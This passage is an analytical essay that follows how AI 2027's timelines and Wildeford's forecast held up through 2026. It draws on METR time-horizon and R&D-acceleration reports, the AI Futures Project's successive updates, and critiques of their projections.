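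They did identify reasons why Washington might or might not start its own AI project. Military competition with China, which also drives the race in AI 2027, could push it to start one. But AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise a project, especially since a tenfold speed-up in research inside a company would be easy for outsiders to miss. Wildeford's later dates would ease the time pressure, because a government with until the 2030s would have several budgets and at least one presidential election in which to decide, rather than the few months it has in the scenario.

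## 2026: how the two forecasts have fared

By the end of 2025 the scenario's authors had moved their dates closer to Wildeford's. In December they replaced the two models behind their April forecast with a single one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

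### Grading the scenario's first year

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, scored each of its measurable predictions by pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A score of 1 means the quantity grew as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI's had reached that figure by October, after six months, so on a simple count of months its pace was about a third of the scenario's.

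| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scores, combined by category, came to about 65% of the scenario's pace. Weighting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse guide. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up well, such as personal-assistant agents that few people used.

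A single percentage hides large differences between the measures. Coding time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had actually published, because that curve contained an error. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which drives the whole plot, was well behind, and that lag matters more to the dispute about 2027 than a late valuation does. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and by the end of the year the speed-up had only reached the level at which they had originally started the story.

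In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those points fall 32 and 51 months after publication, in late 2027 and mid-2029, the same range that Lifland and Kokotajlo give. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which gives August 2027 to the end of 2028 before allowing for that slowdown.

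### Shorter timelines again

80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025 and a sudden change in early 2026, when many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their medians for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, they moved them earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

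| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland's forecast was now roughly back where it started, since his April 2025 median for the slightly harder superhuman coder was also 2030. In January his median had been only about two years later than 2030, so his forecast had moved less than the change in the model suggests. In August he was still very unsure, giving a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

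The April revision had several causes. METR's updated tests showed faster growth, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Based on his impression of Opus 4.6 alone, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. At four months per doubling, that change brings his forecast forward by about six months.

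By August the group was looking for alternatives to time horizons, because the horizon an Automated Coder would need and the shape of the trend were still as uncertain as in April 2025. Lifland and colleagues now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they projected the excess over 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median is earlier because it comes from the full model, which combines a version of this method with two others, based on time horizons and revenue.

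The starting value is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. The same calculation would have given May 2029 if Kokotajlo had started from 1.2, and September 2027 if he had started from 4.

### The November revision

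For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

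Five days later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in the subtitle of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster, based on METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They placed this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the probability of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

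The five-month lead depends on the method of comparison. *AI 2027* gives a threefold algorithmic multiplier for January 2027, which makes AI progress as a whole about twice as fast. By that rough arithmetic, a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 is close to the scenario's schedule. At the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic would only be at the level the scenario gives for early 2026.

The new forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a milestone beyond the Automated Coder. One exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without any AI. All the post's authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

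They also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI in its forecast charts. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, so they considered AGI by the end of 2027 roughly an even bet, much less likely than the subtitle implies.

Lifland and colleagues reached their dates for the SAR by several routes:

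| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on a general index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

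Most of these use METR's estimate or figures from AI company staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if five teams had collected separate data. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but thought the group had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and complained that many people were reacting to things they should have taken into account months before.

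Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, made a more basic objection. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. METR's evidence is about AI automating AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They doubt it because the data needed for other kinds of work may be slow to collect, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thought more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration, which would make AI's own contribution smaller than METR guessed.

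Wildeford had a similar doubt in spring 2025. Nobody has yet observed whether an AI that takes over AI research can then learn the harder skills.

### Longer horizons and messier work

In METR's other November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied publicly available models. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Jurkovic, who co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, contributed to the report.

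The result shows that the forecasters who trusted the fast trend in spring 2025 were right. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the time horizon would reach about 7 hours after twenty months if it doubled every seven months, and 32 hours if it doubled every four. Lifland and Jurkovic's central assumption of 4.5 months was, if anything, a little slow. There is also no sign of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts for 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The post puts growth at about tenfold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months.

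Superexponential growth has less support. If the first doubling had taken four months and each later one 10% less, horizons would now be around 96 hours and doubling every two months. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks and individual horizons are imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even multiplying 27 hours by 2.3 gives only 62 hours, well short of 96. If the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this possible bias has not been tested.

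Steady growth at the current rate would also be too slow for the scenario, in which AIs can do tasks that would take a person several years by March 2027, at 80% reliability. At that rate, AIs would need about 22 months, until autumn 2028, to go from 27 hours to one year of work, even at only 50% reliability. The scenario's schedule for coding can therefore hold only if growth accelerates sharply within months or if an Automated Coder is possible with a much shorter horizon.

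According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on easily scored ones. Wildeford was right that a gap exists, but these results don't establish how many months or years it spans.

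Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The ratios for the original AI 2027 curve were over 110. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, they would be only a year and a half behind. Naam's figures suggest they grow more slowly, because from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than either the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

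### Wildeford's forecast a year later

Wildeford's last available dated forecast is from November 2025. A chart in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which follows forecasters up to April 2026, shows that between 2025 and 2026 he moved his AGI forecast to a later date. This makes it more likely that he really changed his mind between the spring, when his median was 2030, and November, when the centre of his interval was later, although the chart rounds the dates on which people made their forecasts. FutureSearch adds that everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, but it doesn't say whether Wildeford was one of them.

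Comparing his 2025 numbers with the AI Futures Project's from November 2026 would be unfair, because the project had another year of evidence. His scepticism looks reasonable given what was known in late 2025. AI progress in 2025 had been slower than in the scenario, and its authors were about to push their dates back.

The events of 2026 count somewhat against Wildeford, who had called the companies' plan to automate science within three years too aggressive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. If the three-year plan slipped in the same proportion, AI would automate science between November 2028 and November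 2034, though this extrapolates from much shorter forecasts. Most of that range falls within the early part of Wildeford's interval of 4 to 20 years.

Nothing has yet shown Wildeford wrong about either forecast, because the companies still have until November 2028 and 2027 hasn't begun. An SAR in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove him wrong, because it need not be AGI or able to automate the rest of science. TED-AI in 2027 would contradict his statement that AGI wasn't coming that year, and his interval would probably fail soon afterwards.

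A year without AGI could be harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but Lifland and colleagues called in the same post for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies did as they asked, Wildeford's prediction about 2027 could come true for a reason unrelated to his doubts about software tasks.
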